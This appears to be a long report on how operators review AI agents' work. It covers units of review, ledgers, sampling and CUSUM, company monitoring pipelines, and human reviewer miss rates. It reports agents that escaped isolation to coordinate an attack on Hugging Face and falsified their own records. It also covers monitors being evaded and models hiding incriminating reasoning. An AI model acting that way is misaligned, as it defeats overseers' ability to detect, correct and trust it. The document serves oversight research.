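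GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing finished runs but the weakest of the five live supervisors, and it scored 14.5 points lower live on the same runs. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, because the model knew that the finished runs had failed, which is a large advantage. Reviewers of finished tasks don't usually know this, so the unit of review can't explain the whole gap. The agents were also making honest mistakes rather than working against anyone. Still, an operator should not assume that a reviewer who does well on finished tasks will do as well on pending actions. Timing also affected the results. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to wait until the last step to make its replacement, its score fell by 17.1 points.

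### The combined work of many agents

The largest unit is everything that a group of agents does, and an incident in July 2026 shows how much work reviewing it takes. Agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI then let three researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

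Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, reading them would take one person 72,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work. The researchers read many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts themselves. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, usually chose those parts. The researchers also read some passages chosen at random and others that OpenAI staff pointed out.

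The researchers left most of the remaining reading to the AI agents. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, which was also too much for the researchers to read. They had no time to use much of the analysis from three of the final sweeps, and they read the results of a fourth quickly.

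To check whether the records were complete, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each. The agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and a probable author for six more. This check mattered because an earlier collection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30 per cent of the activity. With the larger collection, the researchers could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and could put the joint projects in order. Because the agents had worked together, the unit to review was the group, and a reviewer has to establish which agents belong to a group before judging what it did.

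Relying on AI caused problems, and the researchers could observe only some of them. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, and a later sweep for that specific behaviour found it in about 7 per cent of transcripts. A sweep that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence about behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

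The summaries were also biased in favor of the agents they described. In one case, an AI agent summarized a harmful code change without making clear that the change was malicious and that its description was misleading. Wijk called the models' analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to think that the assisting agents would sabotage the investigation, but he expects that future investigators will probably have such a reason. Wijk and colleagues say they are not confident that they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

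The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, and its findings appeared six weeks after the attack ended. Such a review can explain an incident and improve the next safeguard, but it comes too late to stop the attack. Reviewing a smaller unit that still covers a group of agents might stop one. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the exchange and sent over a thousand messages through one shared system. Someone who examined an hour of that system's traffic could perhaps have seen that supposedly separate agents were working together, without reading any transcripts.

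### Ledgers and summaries of long records

Another way to reduce the work of reviewing a large unit is to shorten its record without splitting the unit. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each trajectory once and writes a ledger, a factual account of the agent's actions and their outcomes. This model gives no verdict and does not know which rules will be checked later. A second model then checks each rule against the ledger alone, so an organisation can apply a new rule to past trajectories without rereading the original records.

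Their tests used 900 trajectories. A third came from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents carry out a hidden harmful task alongside the assigned one. The median SHADE-Arena trajectory has 27,800 tokens, which would take a person about 93 minutes to read. The better form of ledger, a chronological account in prose, has a target length of about 1,100 tokens, which would take less than four minutes.

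Nagarajan and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a rule-breaking trajectory gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, so guessing gives 0.5. On SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, a small model scored 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full trajectory. Most of the difference came from a rule against emailing anyone the user has not mentioned, on which the model scored 0.840 with the ledger and 0.591 with the full trajectory. The ledger probably helped because it is short and puts the recipient close to the request, whereas thousands of tokens of search results separate them in the full trajectory.

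However, a larger model with the full trajectory did better on SHADE-Arena rules about single forbidden actions, and on another benchmark's rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts. The ledger also saves tokens only when it is reused. Checking one SHADE-Arena trajectory against eight rules took about a fifth of the tokens that rereading would need, but a single check used slightly more because the model has to write the ledger first.

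The ledgers left out evidence from long tool outputs, especially in computer-use sessions, where an agent works through the screen of an ordinary computer. They also did poorly on rules about the content of messages, since an entry may record that the agent emailed a supplier but omit that the email contained a threat. Harm that lies in wording or intention is harder to preserve in a ledger. Some ledgers also failed to record who had acted, which matters when a customer can operate the same tools as the agent. Scripts took the correct answers for most of the rules from the tool logs, so the good results mainly concern facts that logs contain, such as recipients and amounts.

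Anthropic's summaries of flagged transcripts could lose evidence in similar ways, and the company has not extensively evaluated them. The errors in the Hugging Face investigation suggest that such an evaluation should measure both whether the facts in a summary are correct and how often summaries omit a fact that would have changed the reviewer's judgement.

### Combining the units

No unit passes all four tests without help.

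| Unit | Can a reviewer state the effect? | Compare it with what someone authorised? | Stop or reverse it in time? | Are the edges outside the agent's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Usually | Only with the request at hand | Yes, before it runs | Mostly, but a script can contain many further steps |
| Boundary action with history | Yes | Yes, as far as the history goes | Yes, if it waits for review | Yes, if the software recognises every boundary |
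| Proposed plan | Only the intended effect | Yes | Yes, nothing has happened yet | No, unless software compares later actions with it |
| Finished code change | Yes, for the code itself | Yes | Yes, before release | Partly, as the agent can split its work |
| Whole task | Yes, with enough time | Yes | Only if someone watches it as it grows | Partly, as the agent can pass work to others |
| Work of a group of agents | Often only after an investigation | Hard, as each agent has its own task | Rarely | No, if the agents can find new ways to communicate |

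Each unit of review misses different problems, which is a reason to combine them. When review has to prevent harm, the best candidate is a boundary action shown with its history, because the effect is concrete and still avoidable. Catching harm that builds up gradually still requires review of whole tasks. In both cases, the reviewer compares the work with the user's request or a plan that a person has approved.

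Ledgers could make it feasible to review whole tasks regularly. With an audit budget of five minutes per task, people could read about 1 in 19 tasks of SHADE-Arena length in full. Or they could read the ledger of every task and use the remaining time, about 1.3 minutes per task, to read 1 task in 70 in full and count how often the ledger had left out something important.

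## Selecting which units reach a person

Even with short ledgers, most operators will produce more units than their reviewers can read. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator's agents take 10,000 boundary actions a week and its reviewers have time for 100. The operator could send them every action whose suspicion score passes a threshold, the 100 actions with the highest scores, 100 actions drawn at random, or 100 drawn at random but weighted toward more consequential actions. Each rule misses different kinds of harm, so combining them usually makes sense.

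### Thresholds and quotas

A threshold works for actions that have to wait for review, because software can decide on each one as soon as the monitor scores it. But it does not control the workload, because the number of flags depends on the agents and the monitor, and either can change while the number of reviewers stays the same. In its alignment risk update of April 2026, Anthropic reports that one monitor of its internal agents flagged 0.3 per cent of traffic at first and 1 per cent after Anthropic let it reason before giving a verdict. The newer version also caught more of the harm in most tests, so the change was probably worthwhile. At those rates, though, the operator above would go from 30 flags a week to 100 and have no reviewer time left.

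A single threshold may also not suit records of different lengths. On 20 hard test cases, Anthropic's newer monitor caught the harm 87 per cent of the time. That fell to 63 per cent when 200,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the harm, and to 32 per cent when another 200,000 followed it. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic because in practice the monitor runs many times over one transcript. Still, an operator who sets a threshold using short test records should expect the monitor to miss more harm in long ones.

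Sending reviewers the 100 highest-scoring actions each week keeps their workload fixed. But in a week with 300 harmful actions, at least 200 go unread, and in a quiet week reviewers mostly read harmless ones. The operator also can't tell which scores are highest until the batch is complete, so this rule is better suited to review after the fact. One badly configured project can fill the quota with false alarms unless the operator caps reviews per project.

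A ranking also depends on what its designers thought was important. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but later filtering passed neither on to a person, although Anthropic says it would have wanted to see them. This was probably because the filtering focused on signs of more severe risks.

### Why some reviews should be random

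Random reviews seldom find rare harm. If 5 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, 100 random reviews have only a 5 per cent chance of including at least one. Random reviews are useful mainly for checking the monitor, because reviewers who see only high-scoring actions learn how often it raises false alarms but nothing about harmful actions that it scores low. If the monitor overlooks a form of harm present in 3 per cent of actions, 20 random reviews a week have a 46 per cent chance of including an example in the first week and a 91 per cent chance within four weeks.

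This check is needed even if the monitor does well in tests. Anthropic's newer monitor flagged every transcript in one synthetic set of dangerous behaviour, but almost no transcripts that used a METR tester's best strategy.

A monitor can also be switched off without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through outside vendors, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags, so nothing went to review. Reviewers who chose exchanges by score would have received none from these platforms, just as if the monitor had found no harm. A random draw of one exchange in a million would have given them about 133,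 and the missing scores could have revealed the fault. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

Random reviews also help explain a fall in the number of flags. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better, but less informative reasoning could also account for some of the fall in flags. People could investigate this by reading the actions in a random sample of tasks.

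Financial auditors call sampling statistical only when they select items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the results, and Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, defines it this way. Suppose the operator's reviewers read the 80 highest-scoring actions and a random 20 of the other 9,920. Each random review represents 496 actions, so finding one harmful action suggests that there are hundreds more, though this estimate is very rough. If the 20 reviews find nothing, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that less than 14 per cent of the low-scoring actions are harmful. If a year of such reviews, 1,040 in all, finds nothing, this limit falls to about 0.3 per cent, provided that reviewers recognise the harm and the agents' behaviour stays much the same.

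Selecting every hundredth action is easier than selecting actions at random, but the interval can coincide with a pattern in the work. A guide to audit sampling by Ciferi gives the example of an auditor who checks every tenth invoice when every tenth invoice is a month-end adjustment. A coding agent that runs its tests after every nine commands would cause the same problem, because a reviewer who checked every tenth command would see either only test runs or none.

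Anthropic has made some checks of this kind on the models that monitor its training and score its behavioural tests. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches or other methods that do not depend on a model's score. They did not find many important misses. Anthropic does not say how many of the transcripts were chosen at random, so outsiders can't calculate a miss rate.

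### Weighting by consequence

Simple random selection works poorly when a few important units are mixed with many trivial ones. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments of £1,000 each, and an auditor has time to check 10 of them. Each payment has a 1 per cent chance of selection. If the company adds 9,000 payments of £1, the chance of checking any given £1,000 payment falls to 0.1 per cent, although the total paid out rises by less than 1 per cent.

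Monetary-unit sampling avoids this by selecting units of currency instead of payments. Each pound has the same chance of being selected, so a payment's chance is proportional to its value. In the example, the auditor draws 10 of the 1,009,000 pounds at random and checks the payments that contain them. A £1,000 payment has a chance of about 10 × 1,000 / 1,009,000, or 0.99 per cent, of being checked, which is almost what it was before the trivial payments were added. A £1 payment has a chance of about 1 in 100,000.

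IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard, has an appendix on stratification and value-weighted selection. Stratification means dividing items into groups with similar characteristics, often by value, and sampling each group separately. Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling* quotes the standard's reasons for stratifying. Items within a group vary less, so auditors can take a smaller sample without increasing the risk of a wrong conclusion. They can also direct more effort to the larger items.

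Weighted selection is especially useful for agents because the result depends much less on how finely their work is divided. If a £1,000 payment is split into ten payments of £100, the auditor still has the same chance of drawing at least one of the 1,000 pounds. For a robot, the operator can draw random seconds instead of pounds, so each part of a movement has the same chance of review however many commands the movement is divided into. When a selected payment is one piece of a larger payment, the reviewer should receive the other pieces too.

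Money is a convenient weight because amounts add up and because a larger loss is usually a worse one. The possible substitutes for an agent are less straightforward:

- **Data sent.** Software can count bytes, but a 20-character password can do more damage than a gigabyte of public photographs. The number of confidential records, or of people they concern, is usually a better measure.
- **Permissions used.** These come in levels that do not add up, since no number of ordinary file reads equals one use of an administrator's account. Stratification is more suitable here. Reviewers could see every use of the highest level, one in ten of the next and one in a thousand of the rest.
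- **Force applied.** A robot that presses with 5 newtons for a minute and one that pushes with 300 newtons for a second have the same total of force multiplied by time, but the short push is far more likely to injure someone. Peak force is a better weight, perhaps with a higher value when people are nearby.

The weights largely determine what people see, so the operator should set them before the work begins, preferably with the owners of the data or equipment at risk. Software should then calculate each unit's weight from records that the agent can't edit. If the agent's description affected the weight, the agent could lower its chance of review by calling the action minor. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues for heavier monitoring of high-stakes uses, and contrasts an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on a loan application. Such categories are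 a reasonable starting point but can mislead, since meeting notes can also be sensitive, for example when the meeting is about an unannounced merger.

Weighted selection fails when the recorded weight is too low. An auditor who samples payments by recorded value can't select one that is missing from the books, and an upload logged as one kilobyte has almost no chance of review even if the agent sent a gigabyte. The operator can look for such errors by comparing the recorded total with an independent one, such as the network's count of data sent. Giving every recorded unit a small minimum chance of selection also helps, because some weights will be wrong in ways nobody anticipated.

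### Adding up scores over many small steps

If harm is spread over many small steps, no single step may have a high score or a large consequence. The operator can add up the scores instead. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each step t, the software updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

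The software keeps a running total, Sₜ. At each step it adds the monitor's score, xₜ, and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. It raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit, h. The total starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a long harmless stretch cannot offset later harm.

Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and the operator has standardised them so that harmless steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful activity raises the mean to 0.5. A single score is weak evidence of such a small shift, since about 31 per cent of harmless steps also score above 0.5. With k = 0.25, the total tends to fall by 0.25 a step during harmless work, until it reaches zero, and to rise by 0.25 a step during harmful work. With h = 8.6, false alarms occur about once every 1,000 steps, and the software detects the shift after about 31 steps on average. A threshold on single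 scores would have to be about 3.09 to give the same false-alarm rate, and would detect the shift after about 208 steps on average.

One false alarm in 1,000 steps is still too many for most operators, because a million steps would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Raising h to 17.7 reduces the rate to about one in 100,000 and only roughly doubles the average time to detection, to about 67 steps. A single-step threshold with the same false alarm rate would take about 12,000 steps. The reviewer who receives the alarm should see all the steps since the total was last at zero, because that point is a rough estimate of when the harm began.

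Real scores are often correlated, for example because a monitor rereads nearly the same history at every step. If each score repeats for four steps, the total moves in jumps four times as large, and with h = 8.6 false alarms occur about once every 80 steps instead of once every 1,000. Raising h to about 24 restores the original rate, but detecting the shift then takes about 80 steps on average. Operators should choose h by running the method on long records of ordinary work, because a calculation that assumes independence can be badly wrong.

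Adding up scores does not help if harm doesn't change them. With h = 8.6, the alarm then goes off about once in 1,000 steps whether or not anything is wrong. If harm raises the average score by only 0.1, the alarm still takes about 330 steps. Choosing the best k and h for that shift reduces this only to about 240 steps at the same false-alarm rate.

The operator also has to decide which steps belong in the same total. If the total restarts with every task, the operator cannot use it to detect harm spread over twenty tasks. Anthropic is moving towards keeping records from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to look for patterns across requests. It had to examine many requests over time to catch several attacks that used compromised customer accounts or keys.

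### How Anthropic and OpenAI select internal records

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents uses all four selection rules in some form. Software first takes a random share of most traffic, and the share is larger for traffic that Anthropic considers more consequential. One monitor reads only the model's output, including its reasoning, while a second also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier history. The latest published shares, from August 2026, are:

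| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
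| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. It covers long transcripts better than the table shows, because each sampled exchange includes the history before it. If a transcript contains ten consequential tool calls and the sampling is independent, the monitor has a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. It covers late actions less well, since there may be no later exchange that includes them. About half of the tokens from agent software reach this monitor.

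The monitors then apply a threshold. In April, Anthropic reported that later filtering removes 95 per cent of the second monitor's flags, and that software summarises the rest and gives a researcher around 30 summaries a week. In practice, people read a weekly quota of about 50 records, filled with those the software ranks as most concerning. Anthropic's account of the pipeline does not mention people regularly reading a random sample of unflagged records.

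On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the shares above may already be out of date. Its earlier work largely did not cover evaluations, and it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a new classifier in its internal cybersecurity evaluations blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

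Anthropic has not published a typical delay between a harmful action and its detection, but the delay can last months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer examination and did not find an incident from January until August. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic relied on its own models and on tools that inspect a model's internal workings.

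OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system intended to provide broader coverage and a much faster response. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and use models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also required it whenever Astra uses tools.

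OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If a critical security boundary appears to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is false. Stopping is therefore the default when the evidence is unclear, which matters because an investigation can easily take longer than half an hour. Both deadlines are targets, and the first doesn't count any time before the system flags the activity. OpenAI's August account does not include the number of alerts or the share of records that people read.

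### What outsiders can tell about these pipelines

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot assess the whole process from the published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but a later filter can discard a correctly flagged transcript. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

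GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attack transcripts that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks similar to those a real misaligned model might attempt, because otherwise the review and escalation figures mean little.

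Anthropic's table largely meets the first recommendation. For the second, the closest published result is a small test in which Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. The later filtering surfaced four of them. This is much better than chance, since the filter normally removes 95 per cent of flags, but with only five transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. If the filtering had surfaced 80 out of 100 inserted transcripts, the range would be about 71 to 87 per cent. At 50 reviews a week, reviewing those 80 would take up about 3 per cent of a year's human review, which seems worthwhile for the information.

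Anthropic did not run a similar test of the filtering for its output-only monitor. It also regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new versions miss, so a result from one month may not apply to the next.

The share that reviewers escalate also matters, because reviewers can dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic found that people had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. People judging agents' transcripts could make the same mistake, and inserted transcripts would help show how often they do.

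Anthropic's results are relevant to the fifth recommendation because its output-only monitor's detection rate varied with the test. The monitor flagged 96 per cent of SHADE-Arena conversations that Anthropic had selected for stealth, but only 72 per cent of single synthetic passages of reasoning about harmful actions in high-stakes work. In some of the passages it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic would still like the monitor to catch these when the signal is clear.

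## Measuring what human reviewers catch

Measuring the recognition rate, the last term in the detection chain, requires tests in which someone already knows the right answer. Reviewers in published tests range from people approving commands while busy with other work to people studying a finished task for several minutes, and their recognition rates differ enormously.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

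Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, recruited and paid by a research vendor, did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it could do no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

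Of the 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout the session.

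With this many testers, chance has little effect on the main result (the 95 per cent range is about 12 to 16 per cent). It is less clear which reviewers the result describes. Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants its customers to accept auto mode. Its announcement does not list the dangerous commands. If they closely resembled the classifier's blocking rules, the comparison favoured the classifier. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also does not report how often they refused harmless commands.

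The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a difference between groups of people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not explain what determined when the swap happened. If the timing was not random, the later group may have contained more people who click quickly and so get through more prompts. A decline in attention is still the most natural explanation, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

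The main limitation for setting an audit budget is that nobody had filtered the prompts. The testers had to approve routine commands one after another while trying to finish something else, whereas an auditor's job might be to read 50 transcripts a week that software has already ranked as suspicious. The 13.6 per cent is good evidence against relying on users to approve every command, but it does not measure the recognition rate for a few pre-selected cases.

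### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes. It takes this as a sign that users look at plans more critically. That may be true, but rejection rates can't establish it, because they mix three quantities:

share rejected = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of units that deserve rejection, d is the share of those that people reject, and f is the share of acceptable units that they reject anyway. If 1 command in 1,000 deserves rejection, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of commands. A reviewer who recognises nothing and rejects 3 per cent at random approves 97 per cent, the same rate as Anthropic's users. For plans, a rejection rate of about 39 per cent could mean that 45 per cent of plans were unsuitable and users rejected 80 per cent of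 those and 5 per cent of the rest, or that users rejected 39 per cent of plans at random. People also reject plans for harmless reasons, such as preferring another approach. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to insert both faulty plans and dangerous commands and count how many of each the reviewers catch.

Many commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. An operator who measures only the prompts that users answer will therefore overestimate the share of commands that users review.

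In a separate comparison, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The difference runs in the same direction as the experiment's result, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

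### Reading the record of a finished task

Reviewers who have time to read catch more, but they still miss a great deal. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run for Microsoft Research, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

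In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in to correct the agent. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual and daily aquarium tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket when the basket held only two, an error that reading the log more carefully would not have revealed.

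The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. They also spent longest with the specification, about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. The tasks varied between formats, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a reason for caution about approving plans, since a reviewer who sees a sensible plan can miss a mistake in how it is carried out.

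In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked a specification to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary display and 77 per cent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

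Participants who recognised a wrong answer seemed to do so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271, although with so few people the true effect could be zero. The display also made participants who missed an error more confident, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Reviewers could therefore tell an operator that a new tool helps even if they recognise no more errors with it.

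### Why people miss rare harm

Half of the answers in the third study were wrong. Harm in an agent's ordinary work is far rarer, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported this effect for tasks that resemble looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets missed in the 2005 experiment rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

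Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers among their normal clinical cases, but 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of searches to study still lower rates. Players of a search game spotted 92 per cent of prohibited items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

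Researchers still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 participants with targets in 10 and 50 per cent of displays, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) gathered 62 comparisons from 29 publications and described a more established explanation. According to this explanation, people who expect few targets demand more evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner, while their ability to tell a target from a distractor changes much less.

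Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments with road hazards and images of blood cells in which the effect appeared only if participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. People who review agents seldom get such feedback, so the effect might be weaker for them. But a reviewer who approves a thousand actions and never hears of any harm has received a kind of feedback. None of these experiments used agents' records, and reading a transcript differs from scanning an image.

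If the effect carries over, the choice of monitor affects both the recognition rate and the workload. In the earlier example with a million actions, 9 of the 10,009 flags were real, or 0.09 per cent, a lower share than the one at which the players missed most items. With the monitor that scored whole tasks, 9 of 19 flags were real. A reviewer would have good reason to expect harm in each of those 19 tasks and would probably look harder.

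### More changes for each reviewer

A heavier workload can also reduce review, even if no one decides to review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, an active developer was opening about 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

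The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give. However, He and colleagues could not observe how carefully anyone read, and some reviewers may have read closely before approving without comment.

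The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures can miss security flaws and gradual damage to the code. Reviewers did not treat AI-written changes as a formality. These changes attracted about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging.

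The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined 224 organisations that develop AI in public code repositories and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based partly on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, links those loads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The developers also said that AI tools helped them understand changes and decide which ones needed attention.

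### When sending more cases catches less

Turan's simulation, in which a tiring reviewer lets more dangerous actions through when everything goes to review, turns this concern into a formula. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ cases recognises a dangerous action with probability:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The capacity, C, is the number of cases the reviewer can handle before tiring. Turan tried capacities of 10, 25 and 50, and the best share of actions to send for review was 64, 64 and 72 per cent respectively. When the capacity was 10, the best setting let through 56 per cent of the dangerous actions, compared with 69 per cent under full review.

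With a capacity of 25, reliability averages about 65 per cent over 80 reviews (64 per cent of Turan's 125 actions) and about 48 per cent over all 125. The last 45 reviews add only as many catches as nine fully attentive reviews would, and they take attention away from more suspicious actions. If the actions arrive in random order, reviewing all 125 catches more only when the 45 least suspicious actions contain at least a third as many dangerous ones as the other 80. The result therefore depends on the monitor as well as on fatigue. If the monitor's scores carried no information, sending more actions to review would always catch more in this model, because reliability never falls below 20 per cent.

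Turan assumed this curve instead of measuring it. The simulated reviewer never recovers with rest and starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17 per cent. Their decline has roughly the shape Turan assumed, but it may have another cause. After 50 harmless prompts, a reviewer may be tired or may have stopped expecting harm. A break would help with tiredness, but a reviewer who has stopped expecting harm needs to see it more often. An operator can tell which applies by testing reviewers just before and just after a break.

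### Inserting known cases

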